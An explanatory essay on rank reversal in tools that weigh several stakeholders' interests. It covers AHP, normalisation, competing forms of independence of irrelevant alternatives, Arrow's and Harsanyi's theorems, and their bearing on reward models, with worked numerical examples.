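# Rank reversal when AI systems weigh several stakeholders' interests

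## What rank reversal is and how a tool weighs stakeholders

Rank reversal happens when a method for ranking options swaps the order of two of them even though neither the options nor anyone's comparison of them has changed. The usual trigger is adding or removing a third option, but counting another person's views can have the same effect. Decision analysts have argued about rank reversal since the early 1980s. It matters for any software that ranks plans, policies or pieces of text on behalf of several people. Some of this software applies a fixed formula to scores that people supply. Some learns its scoring from data, as with a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons so that it can score a language model's answers.

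A stakeholder here is a person or group whose interests the tool counts. The option set, which economists call the menu, is all the options the tool compares on one occasion.

### A copy that changes the winner

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, gave the first example of the effect. In their example, one decision maker weighs several criteria. The arithmetic is the same if each criterion is replaced by a stakeholder, as in the similar case below.

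A town's planning software compares three plans for a street, A, B and C. Three groups, residents, shopkeepers and bus riders, have each scored the plans from 1 to 10, and the software gives each group's scores a weight of one third.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Shopkeepers | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Bus riders | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

Bus riders hand out 18 points and the other groups 11, so the software divides each group's scores by that group's sum. It then averages the three results for each plan:

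- A: (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) ÷ 3 = (0.091 + 0.818 + 0.444) ÷ 3 = 0.451
- B: (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) ÷ 3 = (0.818 + 0.091 + 0.500) ÷ 3 = 0.470
- C: (1/11 + 1/11 + 1/18) ÷ 3 = (0.091 + 0.091 + 0.056) ÷ 3 = 0.079

Plan B wins narrowly. Now someone submits plan D, a copy of B, and every group gives it the score it gave B. The sums rise to 20 for residents, 12 for shopkeepers and 27 for bus riders, and the software runs again:

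- A: (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27) ÷ 3 = (0.050 + 0.750 + 0.296) ÷ 3 = 0.365
- B: (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27) ÷ 3 = (0.450 + 0.083 + 0.333) ÷ 3 = 0.289
- C: (1/20 + 1/12 + 1/27) ÷ 3 = (0.050 + 0.083 + 0.037) ÷ 3 = 0.057
- D: the same as B, 0.289

A now leads B, and by more than B ever led A. No group touched its scores for either plan.

*Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) works through these same numbers with criteria in the columns. Peng, Liu and Wu (2025) trace the table to a 1990 critique by the decision theorist James Dyer. Belton and Gear, by contrast, had derived their scores from pairwise judgements. The swap follows from the formula, and anyone can check it by hand, but it doesn't show how often tools in use produce such swaps.

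### Score, rescale, weight, combine

The planning software took four steps, and most tools of this kind take some version of them.

1. It scores each option for each stakeholder. Write *s*ᵢ(*x*) for the score of option *x* for stakeholder *i*.
2. It rescales each stakeholder's scores so that they can be added, a step that goes by the name of normalisation. Here that means dividing by a number *k*ᵢ, the sum of stakeholder *i*'s scores over the option set.
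3. It gives each stakeholder a weight *w*ᵢ. The weights add up to 1.
4. It combines the results into one total per option and sorts the options by that total.

In one line, the total for option *x* is

V(*x*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*x*)/*k*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂(*x*)/*k*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*x*)/*k*ₙ

The notation is close to that of *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991), which multiplies by a constant where this formula divides. A stakeholder's influence depends on both the stated weight *w*ᵢ and the divisor *k*ᵢ. The effective weight, *w*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ, is what one raw point from stakeholder *i* adds to an option's total. In the street case, the stated weights stayed at one third, but plan D cut the residents' effective weight from 1/33 to 1/60 and the shopkeepers' only from 1/33 to 1/36, so the residents' favourite fell behind.

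Tools differ at every step. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is a widely used method with a fixed formula that turns judgements of the form "how many times more important is this than that?" into numerical weights, and users often get their scores the same way. Ishizaka and Siraj name Expert Choice and MakeItRational as the leading AHP software packages. Both let the user choose between dividing by the sum, as above, and dividing by the best score. NASA has also used AHP. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) describes a NASA manual in which astronauts compared 20 capabilities of a space habitat pair by pair and AHP converted the answers into a ranking. Other tools replace the weighted sum in step four with a product or a vote. A reward model combines these steps, because training turns many people's comparisons into a single score per answer,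 and usually nobody sets a weight for each person by hand.

### Clones and dominated options

Plan D is a clone of B, meaning an exact or near copy of an option already in the set. Plan C is a dominated option, meaning that some other option is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. Both A and B dominate C. An exact clone is not dominated by its original, because the two tie for every stakeholder.

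In the early debate, the AHP proponents Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas objected to the example because D was just a copy of B. Peng and colleagues recount that Dyer answered with a near copy. If D scores 8, 1 and 8 where B scores 9, 1 and 9, it is worse than B for residents and bus riders and no better for shopkeepers, so no one who can choose B has a reason to choose D. The sums become 19, 12 and 26, and the totals are 0.370 for A, 0.301 for B, 0.058 for C and 0.271 for D, so A still overtakes B.

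An inferior option can change the ranking even when it resembles its superior less closely. Schoner takes two equally weighted criteria on which A scores 1 and 3 and B scores 3 and 1. When each score is divided by the sum of scores on its criterion, both options total one half. Adding C, which scores 2 and 1 and is dominated by B, changes the totals to 23/60 for A, 21/60 for B and 16/60 for C. This only breaks a tie, but if B had started slightly ahead, adding C would have reversed the order of A and B.

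Some authors use "rank reversal" more broadly. Mazurek and Calvo, for example, include changes of order caused by a new comparison scale or a new method of deriving weights. Those changes alter how the tool turns people's comparisons into weights, so a new order is less puzzling than when a copy of B defeats B.

### Three conditions called IIA

The street software fails a condition that many writers call "independence of irrelevant alternatives", or IIA. The name covers at least three conditions, and a tool can meet one and fail another.

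Menu independence means that removing an option doesn't change the order of the remaining options. The street software violates it, because removing D flips A and B back to their earlier order.

Arrow's IIA, a condition in the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on collective choice, requires the collective order of the options on offer to depend only on individual preferences among those options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow's framework holds the options and the people fixed, and that the condition compares what the procedure would yield if the same people had different preferences. If "preferences" means the groups' scores, the street software meets the condition because nothing outside the option set enters the calculation.

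Conversely, a tool can break Arrow's IIA but keep menu independence. Suppose it takes each person's utilities, which are numbers for how strongly they prefer things, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 over every conceivable option, and adds them. Ann's utilities for *x*, *y* and *z* are 10, 5 and 0, and Ben's are 6, 10 and 0. Only *x* and *y* are on offer. After rescaling, *x* wins with 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, against 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for *y*. If Ann's utility for *z* then falls to −10, her rescaled utility for *y* rises to 15/20 = 0.75, and *y* wins with 1.75. The tool breaks Arrow's IIA because the ranking of *x* and *y* changed though neither person changed their mind about them. It keeps menu independence because the scale doesn't depend on which options are on offer.

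Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that this separation is general. They point out that Arrow assumed menu independence without listing it among his conditions. They show that no rule can satisfy both menu independence and Arrow's IIA while also producing a collective ranking that obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, respecting unanimous preferences, and treating people alike. Weakening either condition leads to a form of relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. If menu independence is weakened just enough, and there are enough conceivable options, the only rule left is the one that rescales over the option set. If Arrow's IIA is weakened instead, the only rule left is Ann and Ben's.

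Arrow's condition often appears in a pairwise form, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this form, the order of two options may depend only on preferences between those two. The street software fails this version because the scores for D affect the order of A and B. Peitler and Schlag note that the pairwise form follows from the form given above only if menu independence also holds.

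Luce's axiom, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, is about chances. It says that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same whatever else is on offer. Where every option has some chance, this amounts to giving each option a fixed positive number and choosing in proportion to those numbers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*

A 2025 paper on training language models uses "IIA" for menu independence, whereas *RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses it for Luce's axiom, which it illustrates with pets. A standard logit model, which chooses in proportion to fixed numbers, picks "dog" and "cat" half the time each when they are the only options. If "feline" is added, the model picks each word a third of the time. The ratio of dog to cat stays at one to one, as the axiom requires, but dog's share falls from a half to a third because of a second word for the same animal, the cat. The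 paper's alternative, the dichotomy model, leaves dog at a half and gives cat and feline a quarter each, which breaks the axiom but looks more sensible.

A variant of the pets example shows that menu independence can hold when Luce's axiom fails. Suppose a person picks dog 60% of the time and cat 40%, and adding "feline" splits only the cat's share, giving 20% to each. The ratio of dog to cat moves from 3:2 to 3:1, but dog stays ahead of cat whatever is on offer. Ann and Ben's tool shows that Luce's axiom can hold when Arrow's IIA fails. If the tool chose at random in proportion to its totals, the ratio of *x* to *y* would be 1.6 to 1.5 with or without *z* on offer, but it would still shift when Ann changed her mind about *z*.

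Luce described his axiom, which is also called IIA, as a probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) makes this exact by proving that Luce's axiom holds if and only if the options with any chance of selection satisfy a consistency condition that Arrow proposed for choice, and the chances among those options follow the rules of conditional probability. But this consistency condition compares what a chooser picks from a large set with what the same chooser picks from a smaller one, so it is related to menu independence and different from the IIA of Arrow's theorem.

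Readers of a test result therefore need to check which condition was tested. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested research prototypes of two learned systems on synthetic preference data. The first used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. When the options were R and B, the RLHF policy put almost all its probability on B, the majority's choice. When the data included a third option, G, it put almost all its probability on R. The second system learned a maximal lottery, a random choice among options that at least half the voters like at least as well as any other lottery. It favored B both times. The paper concludes that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but that claim is too strong if it means menu independence. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, the maximal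 lottery gives each option a probability of one third. If C is removed, A beats B by two votes to one and gets all the probability.

### Three conditions on who counts

A tool can also change its order because the list of stakeholders changed. Three conditions cover this side.

The indifferent-stakeholder condition, called separability in the literature, requires that adding a stakeholder who is indifferent between two options does not change their order. Reinforcement requires that if two groups each rank *x* over *y*, the merged group does too. Participation requires that joining never makes the result worse for the stakeholder who joins.

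A tool that ranks options by their median score can violate all of these conditions. Suppose three stakeholders score *x* at 4, 5 and 5 and *y* at 0, 4 and 9. The medians are 5 and 4, so *x* leads. If a fourth stakeholder gives both options 9, the median for *x* stays at 5 but the median for *y* rises to 6.5 (halfway between 4 and 9), so *y* leads even though the newcomer has no preference between them. If the newcomer instead gives *x* 10 and *y* 9, the medians are again 5 and 6.5. This violates participation, because someone who prefers *x* has made *y* win by joining. It also violates reinforcement, because the original three stakeholders and the newcomer, treated as a group of one, each rank *x* first, but the combined group ranks it second.

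The street software passes these three tests, despite its trouble with plan D. Each group's divisor depends only on that group's own scores, so as long as the existing groups keep their weights in proportion, a new group just adds one more term to every total. If the new group is indifferent between two options, it adds the same amount to both. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that a tool will behave well when the options change.

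When weights are grouped, a criterion or stakeholder that favors no option can still affect the ranking. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) credits Finan and Hurley with discovering in 2002 that removing a criterion on which all options score alike can reverse ranks in a multilevel AHP hierarchy. Adding an indifferent stakeholder can also reverse them. Suppose residents and businesses each hold half the weight. The only resident scores *x* at 0.7 and *y* at 0.3, while businesses score them at 0.35 and 0.65, so *x* wins by 0.525 to 0.475. A second resident, who is indifferent, then joins and takes half of the residents' share. The residents' combined scores become 0.6 for *x* and 0.4 for *y*, and *y* wins by 0.525 to 0.475. Mazurek and Calvo present reversal from removing such a criterion as a hazard of additive models in general, using illustrative numbers. However, it cannot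 happen in a single-level sum if the remaining weights keep their proportions.

### Where the subject comes from

These ideas come from three fields, and each covers a different part of the tool. The reversal examples come from multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of how to choose when criteria conflict. Thomas Saaty developed AHP in this field, and the literature grew quickly after Belton and Gear's short paper. Mazurek and Calvo cite a review that covers more than 130 publications. In most of that work, criteria take the place that people have in a stakeholder tool.

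Social choice theory has been about people from the start. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet analysed voting procedures in the 1780s. In 1951 Arrow started instead from a list of properties and asked which procedures have them. He allowed only rankings as input because he thought it makes no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A procedure that takes only rankings has no rescaling step.

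Utility theory allows the addition. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. As Peitler and Schlag observe, the theorem does not identify the weights, so the numbers in steps two and three must come from elsewhere. Luce and Howard Raiffa included a version of independence in their 1957 axioms for individual decisions. Under it, adding an option that an old one equals or dominates should not affect which old options are best, provided the new option carries no information about the old ones. AHP's defenders and critics such as Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, still disagree about whether a reversal without such information is always an error.

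## Which changes should leave the order alone

Both sides of the dispute over rank reversal accept that the order of options may change when people change their minds. They disagree about whether two options may swap places when nobody has changed their mind. An auditor has to take a position on this before testing a tool, because otherwise a test result has no meaning.

### The case that reversal is a defect

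Belton and Gear presented their copied option as evidence of a shortcoming in AHP. In the street example too, no group learned anything new about A or B from the copy, so A's win must come from the arithmetic alone.

*Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Dyer, 1990) calls the method's rankings "arbitrary" and attributes this to an assumption about weights. AHP users normally decide how much each criterion matters without reference to how the options score on it. The street software went wrong because its weights stayed at one third each while plan D changed what a resident's point was worth. Dyer proposed borrowing from multiattribute utility theory, a rival method that scores options on scales set in advance and ties the weights to those scales.

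A ranking that depends on the option list also gives power to whoever writes the list. The shopkeepers, who favor plan A, could have submitted plan D themselves, and D would not have needed any supporters. Thomas Saaty, who invented AHP, gave good examples of this tactic, though he did not consider it a fault in the method. His *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* describes a marketing trick in which a firm advertises a car it never builds, so that buyers switch from a cheap model to a more efficient one. In his printed numbers, however, the efficient car already leads by 0.67 to 0.60 before the phantom car is added, so there is no switch.

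Saaty gives an older example of rank reversal in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*. He compares two products on quality and price, weighted equally. Product A is five times as good as B on quality, and B is three times as good as A on price. Dividing each score by the total for its criterion puts A ahead, 0.542 to 0.458. Adding a third product, C, which matches A on quality but is half as good on price, puts B ahead of A, 0.379 to 0.338, with C last at 0.283. The judgements about A and B have not changed, and A dominates C. Dividing by the best score on each criterion would have kept A ahead of B, 0.667 to 0.600, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of divisor.

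In *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) extended the criticism of AHP to two other methods, ELECTRE II and III. These methods rank options by comparing them in pairs, checking whether enough of the weighted criteria favor one over the other and whether any criterion counts heavily against it. Wang and Triantaphyllou reasoned that nobody can know the truly best option in a real decision, so it is easier to check a method's consistency than whether its answers are right. In their view, an effective method keeps the same winner when a worse option replaces one of the losers. Both ELECTRE methods failed this test, ELECTRE II on data from a real decision about where to build a wastewater plant in Ireland.

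### The case that the order may rightly move

Saaty complained that Dyer never explained what "arbitrary" meant. In reply, he pointed to a NATO-sponsored meeting in Porto, where groups using different methods had less than two hours to rank 19 toasters. Only the AHP group finished, and it ranked four of its top five as a British consumer magazine had. The exercise is some evidence that AHP is practical and gives sensible answers, but it doesn't address Dyer's charge, because nobody added or withdrew a toaster.

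The more serious defence of rank reversal is that a new option can change the context of a decision. Mazurek and Calvo attribute this argument to Saaty and Vargas, who published *The Legitimacy of Rank Reversal* in 1984. According to Saaty, people create rank in two ways. Someone with experience rates each option against a standard, as a gourmet rates restaurants, and a new restaurant doesn't change the old ratings. People who lack a standard compare the options with each other, so how good an option seems depends on the others available. A method that always preserves rank would suit only people who have a standard.

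Saaty's main example is scarcity. In a story he takes from the psychologists Corbin and Marley, a woman in a small town is choosing between two hats when the clerk finds a second copy of one of them. She buys the other hat because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same one. Saaty puts numbers on a version in which she first prefers hat A. Style has a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. A is three times as good as B on style and equal to it on rareness, so A leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Once a copy of A turns up, she judges B six times as good as A on rareness, and B wins by about 0.51 to 0.25.

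If the woman doesn't make the new rareness judgement, the three hats tie on rareness and A stays ahead of B by 0.37 to 0.26. Once she makes it, B wins whether the method divides by the sum or by the best score. So B wins because she changed her view of A, not because of the divisor. Since her comparison of the two hats has changed, this is not a rank reversal in the strict sense.

Schoner concluded that if scarcity matters, it should be a separate criterion on which people judge the options directly. Saaty later rejected this. Suppose the shop sells computers instead of hats. The judgements are the same, but nobody minds owning a common computer, so the buyer sticks with the better one however many copies there are. Saaty concluded that the decision maker must say whether the number of copies matters, and that this number cannot be a criterion because it would make the options depend on each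 other.

This is hard to reconcile with his hat example, which has a criterion called rareness. A deeper problem is that a formula given identical judgements for hats and computers must return identical rankings. A person has to distinguish the two cases by choosing the divisor, and that person can also say directly whether scarcity matters.

Options can also have equal scores without anyone trying to manipulate the ranking. In Schoner's example, someone is choosing a summer activity based on enjoyment and heart health, and tennis ranks ahead of golf. If hiking is added with the same scores as tennis, AHP may rank golf first, even though tennis and hiking each beat golf when compared with it alone. A rule against submitting copies would not exclude hiking, because it is not a copy of tennis in any ordinary sense.

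An example from the economist Amartya Sen is harder to answer. As Peitler and Schlag retell it, a dinner guest who can take the last apple or nothing may well prefer to take nothing. If there is a second apple, the same guest may prefer to take one. Taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else, so the second apple changes the act, even though the guest has learned nothing new and made no error. Peitler and Schlag conclude that fairness can depend on which options are feasible, so a planner should be free to take the option set into account.

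A tool can handle the apple case without giving up menu independence if stakeholders score "leaves some for others" as part of each option. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are then different options, so no reversal remains. But if a designer may redescribe options whenever the list changes, menu independence no longer forbids anything. A reasonable limit is to allow a new description only if it is reflected in a score that some stakeholder supplied.

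### Interests, information or arithmetic

With the apple and the hats, a new option changes what people want from the old ones, but in other cases it only gives them information. Zalkind illustrates these cases with an example from Luce and Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, and picks salmon because the cook may be poor. The waiter then mentions that snails and frog's legs are also available. The diner detests both but switches to steak, having inferred that only a good restaurant would serve them. Zalkind models this by splitting each dish into excellent, good and fair-to-poor versions, each with a probability. The probabilities can change while the diner values each version the same as before.

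Schoner offers a test for such cases, which is to remove the new option and see whether the reversal remains. If the waiter says that the frog's legs have run out, the diner still wants the dish they switched to, because the evidence about the kitchen remains. A reversal caused by the divisor disappears along with the new option, as it did when removing plan D put B back in front. The test is easy to run, but it gives the wrong answer for the apple. If someone else takes the second apple, the polite guest goes back to taking nothing, so the test treats the guest's reversal as a fault when it isn't one.

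Zalkind's own rule handles both. It lets the decision maker revise any earlier judgement once the new option is known. A reversal is justified if it results from such a revision, and unjustified if the method swaps two old options when the decision maker has revised nothing. In one of Zalkind's examples, a buyer compares two objects on capacity, attractiveness and safety. A third object looks so unsafe that she decides to give safety more weight, and the first two swap places. Zalkind accepts this swap because the buyer chose to change the weight.

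People can also revise their assessments for bad reasons. Saaty cites a sales tactic in which a $300 product loses to a $150 one until the seller puts a similar $1,000 product beside it, which makes the $300 product look like good value. The buyers have changed their assessment, but they may have learned nothing about the product. Schoner answers arguments of this type by saying that psychologists study such effects to warn people about them. A tool that prompts stakeholders to rescore after every new option therefore needs a record of who changed which score and why, because otherwise whoever controls the list of options can manipulate the ranking through the stakeholders instead of through the arithmetic.

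In some supposed counterexamples, the order changes because of how the ranking is calculated. Saaty borrows one from the decision theorist Zeleny. One gamble pays 4 if a certain event happens and 3 if it doesn't, and another pays 6 or 0. The first is better whenever the event's probability is below 0.6, so if every probability is equally likely, the first gamble is better 60% of the time. Suppose a third gamble always pays 3.3. It is the best of the three when the probability is below 0.3, the first is best between 0.3 and 0.6, and the second is best above 0.6. The second gamble now comes first most often, 40% of the time. But the average payoffs of the three gambles are 3.5, 3.0 and 3.3, so anyone who ranks by average payoff still puts the first gamble ahead of the second. The reversal comes from counting first places, the same method that lets similar candidates split a vote.

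Some analysts doubt that a reversal has to be judged right or wrong. Figueira and Roy (2009), in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"*, answered Wang and Triantaphyllou by proposing a different philosophy for interpreting ELECTRE results. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, call this the constructivist view. On this view, no true ranking exists for the tool to uncover, and an unstable order reflects how little can be concluded from purely ordinal data. That is a fair point about close calls, but it is a reason for the tool to report a tie instead of a winner. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversal does not by itself invalidate AHP but makes it necessary to identify which situations suit the method.

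The two sides agree on some situations. Schoner objects that when an admissions committee compares applicants with each other, the second day's applications can reorder the first day's. Saaty also wants rank preserved in university admissions, along with hospital admissions and military promotions, because fairness matters there and nobody controls who applies. He would let ranks change when the people deciding also control which options to consider. That seems backwards for a tool that serves several stakeholders, because whoever controls the list could use it to steer the result.

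### What options off the list can reveal

*Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) criticises Arrow's IIA on different grounds, but its criticism does not defend tools like the street software. Pearce imagines choosing between two options, *x* and *y*, for five kindergarten children. Four prefer *x*, so Pearce does too. Pearce then learns that the four would get 1,001 toys each under *x* and 1,000 under *y*, and that the fifth has a fatal illness that will be treated only under *y*. No child's ranking has changed, but Pearce now prefers *y*. As Pearce notes, Arrow's IIA excludes nothing when there are only two options, so the example at first shows only that rankings leave out how much is at stake.

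Peitler and Schlag turn it into a case about IIA by adding four options that are conceivable but unavailable. In each, a different one of the four healthy children dies and the others get 1,001 toys each. Suppose, for illustration, that every child's utility is 1 for 1,001 toys, 0.999 for 1,000 toys and 0 for death. A planner who rescales each child's utilities over *x* and *y* alone gives *x* 4 points and *y* 1. Rescaling over all six options gives *x* 4 points and *y* 4.995. The extra options put death on each healthy child's scale, so the extra toy counts for 0.001 points, as it should, instead of 1. Arrow's IIA forbids the planner to take those options into account.

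A planner can consult these extra options without adding them to the option set. A planner who does so every time uses the same scale whatever is on offer, and so preserves menu independence, as Ann and Ben's tool did. The kindergarten example is therefore a good reason to ask stakeholders about outcomes that are not on offer, but not to let an available option that nobody wants change the order of the others.

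Arrow defended IIA with a story about an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He argued that the count should remove that candidate's name and use only the order of the rest. Pearce replies that the dead candidate can still be informative, because where voters placed that candidate hints at how strongly they feel about the others. The hint can mislead because, as Sen observes in a passage Pearce quotes, many options can fall within a small gap in someone's preferences while a large gap happens to be empty.

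### Arrow's theorem and Proposition 1

Arrow's theorem covers rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into one collective ranking. If there are finitely many people and at least three options, no such rule can meet three conditions together:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too (the Pareto principle).
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
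- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (the pairwise form of IIA).

Many economists found the result disturbing. Pearce reads it as showing that an observer who respects unanimity and appoints no dictator has to use what people think of third options, and that IIA therefore discards useful information.

Peitler and Schlag's Proposition 1 is the conflict between menu independence and Arrow's IIA that came up earlier. It gives the rule more to work with than Arrow did, because people's preferences now cover lotteries over options and so show how large one gap is relative to another. Even so, no rule can meet both conditions and these three axioms as well:

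- **Rationality:** for every option set, the collective ranking obeys the standard axioms of expected utility.
- **Strong Pareto:** if everyone finds *x* at least as good as *y*, so does the collective ranking, and it puts *x* strictly ahead if anyone strictly prefers it.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging preferences between people changes nothing.

Two people and three options are enough to show the conflict. Menu independence and Arrow's IIA together imply that the order of any two options depends only on how Ann and Ben rank those two. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who prefers which option, so whenever they disagree about a given pair, the result is always the same, either a win for one particular option or a tie. Whatever the results for the three pairs, we can label the options so that *x* does at least as well as *y*, and *y* at least as well as *z*. Suppose Ann ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*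 and Ben ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. They disagree about *x* and *y*, and about *y* and *z*, so a consistent ranking must put *x* at least level with *z*. But both prefer *z* to *x*, so this ranking violates Pareto.

A designer therefore has to give something up, and a public tool can hardly do without consistency, respect for unanimity or equal treatment. Rescaling over the option set gives up menu independence, which lets people steer the result by adding or removing options. Rescaling over all conceivable outcomes gives up Arrow's IIA and requires someone to decide which outcomes count as conceivable. That person gains some power over the ranking, but can be made to set the scale before knowing which options it will help. *PEJWAK* (2026) proves the matching guarantee for a newly proposed ranking formula: if the weights and the ends of each scale do not depend on the option set, adding or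 deleting options leaves every other option's score unchanged.

The proposition covers only rules based on preferences alone, so the town can also avoid it by assuming that a point means the same from every group. It can then add the raw scores, and B beats A by 19 to 18 with or without plan D. But bus riders then gain influence by handing out more points than the other groups, and the town can't tell from the scores alone whether they care more or just mark generously.

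### What to require of a tool

The AHP dispute is about options, so any rule about how new stakeholders may affect the order needs a separate justification. A new stakeholder who is indifferent between two options gives no reason to reorder them. Suppose instead that a second shopkeepers' group joins the street example with the same scores as the first, and all four groups get equal weight. A then beats B by 0.543 to 0.375. The second group should have that effect if it represents different people, but if the same shopkeepers have registered twice, the tool has counted their views twice.

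| Change | Behaviour to require | Would the two sides still disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of an existing option | The other options keep their order, and so does the original against each of them. If scarcity matters, stakeholders score it directly. | **Yes.** Saaty would let the number of copies affect the order through the divisor. |
| A dominated option | The existing options keep their order as long as nobody revises a score or weight. | **Yes.** Saaty accepts a swap when people judge options against each other and have no outside standard. |
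| An informative option | Stakeholders may revise scores and weights, and the tool records each revision. Undoing the revisions restores the old order. | No. Both sides accept a swap that follows from changed judgements. |
| An indifferent stakeholder | Options between which the newcomer is indifferent keep their order. | Outside their dispute. |
| A duplicated stakeholder | If one person or group appears twice, the tool merges the entries and the order stays. If different people share the same views, they count in full. | Outside their dispute. |
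| A stakeholder with views | The order may change, but only in the newcomer's favor: if *x* led *y* and the newcomer prefers *x*, then *x* still leads. | Outside their dispute. |

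## Putting stakeholders' interests on a common scale

Whether adding a clone or a dominated option changes a tool's ranking of the other options depends mainly on how the tool makes different stakeholders' scores comparable. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for summing scores, but it doesn't specify how to make them comparable.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each option. A person who obeys the expected-utility axioms ranks lotteries as if each option had a number, its utility, and a higher average utility were always better. If society also ranks lotteries this way and respects unanimity, its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, explain that the weights are all positive if society prefers one lottery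 to another whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers the reverse. The weights are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not.

Even then, the weights are unique only once someone has chosen each person's utility numbers, which have no natural zero or unit. If Ann's utilities for three options are 10, 5 and 0, then 100, 50 and 0 describe the same choices between lotteries. Switching to the larger numbers cuts Ann's weight to a tenth and leaves society's ranking unchanged. A stated weight therefore means little by itself, because the ranking depends on the effective weight, which combines the stated weight with the scale of the utilities.

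Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require equal treatment either. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time, so the weights can change when the preferences do. A planner could give almost no weight to people with "bad taste", or extra weight to someone with unusual preferences, and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's axioms.

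Amartya Sen raised the deeper objection that people's choices between lotteries don't show which numbers measure their welfare, and Weymark later made it precise. If all of Ann's utilities are positive, squaring each lottery's average utility leaves her ranking of lotteries unchanged, so the squared number could be the one that measures her welfare. If it is, society's ranking does not follow the sum of people's welfare. Karni and Weymark reply by setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, and making the moral judgement that equal differences on that scale are equally important for everyone. They concede that this treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being.

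Normalisation sets the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified, even when the software's designers never thought of normalisation as a moral choice.

### How the option set gets into the weights

Take two stakeholders with equal weight and these scores:

| | *x* | *y* | *w* | *z* (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 13 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

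Rescaling by range subtracts a stakeholder's lowest score and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest. With *x*, *y* and *w* on offer, both gaps are 10. Option *x* gets 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and *y* gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so *y* leads. (Equal weights multiply every total by the same number, so the sums here omit them.)

Then someone adds *z*, which both stakeholders score at 0. Every other option dominates it. Stakeholder 1's range is still 10, because stakeholder 1 already scored *w* at 0, but stakeholder 2's range doubles to 20. Now *x* gets 1 + 0.65 = 1.65, *y* still gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and *x* leads.

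The reason shows up in the difference between the two totals:

V(*x*) − V(*y*) = (*w*₁/*k*₁)[*s*₁(*x*) − *s*₁(*y*)] + (*w*₂/*k*₂)[*s*₂(*x*) − *s*₂(*y*)]

Anything the tool subtracts from all of a stakeholder's scores cancels out when it compares *x* and *y*, so the result depends only on the raw gaps and the effective weights *w*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ. The raw gaps depend only on *x* and *y*, but if the divisor *k*ᵢ comes from the option set, the effective weights depend on the option set too. Here stakeholder 1 prefers *x* by 4 points and stakeholder 2 prefers *y* by 7, so *x* leads when stakeholder 1's effective weight is more than 7/4 = 1.75 times stakeholder 2's. The two weights were equal before *z* was added. Adding *z* halved stakeholder 2's effective weight, which raised the ratio to 2 and put *x* ahead.

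The same formula, with more terms, covers any number of stakeholders, and it shows when changing the divisors leaves the order unchanged. If all stakeholders rank *x* and *y* the same way, no set of positive effective weights can reverse them. If all the divisors grow by the same factor, the totals shrink in proportion and the order stays the same. The order can reverse only if stakeholders disagree about the two options, the divisors change by different factors, and the lead is small enough for the change to overturn.

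It also shows one way to correct the problem. When stakeholder 2's range doubles, the tool can double stakeholder 2's stated weight, which gives *x* 2.3 and *y* 2.6. According to Ishizaka and Siraj's account of the exchange, Belton and Gear similarly proposed in 1985 that the criterion weights be set again when an option is added. Ishizaka and Siraj object that this contradicts AHP's principle of setting weights independently of the options. It does, but the principle is at fault, because a weight set without regard to the divisor doesn't fix how much a point is worth.

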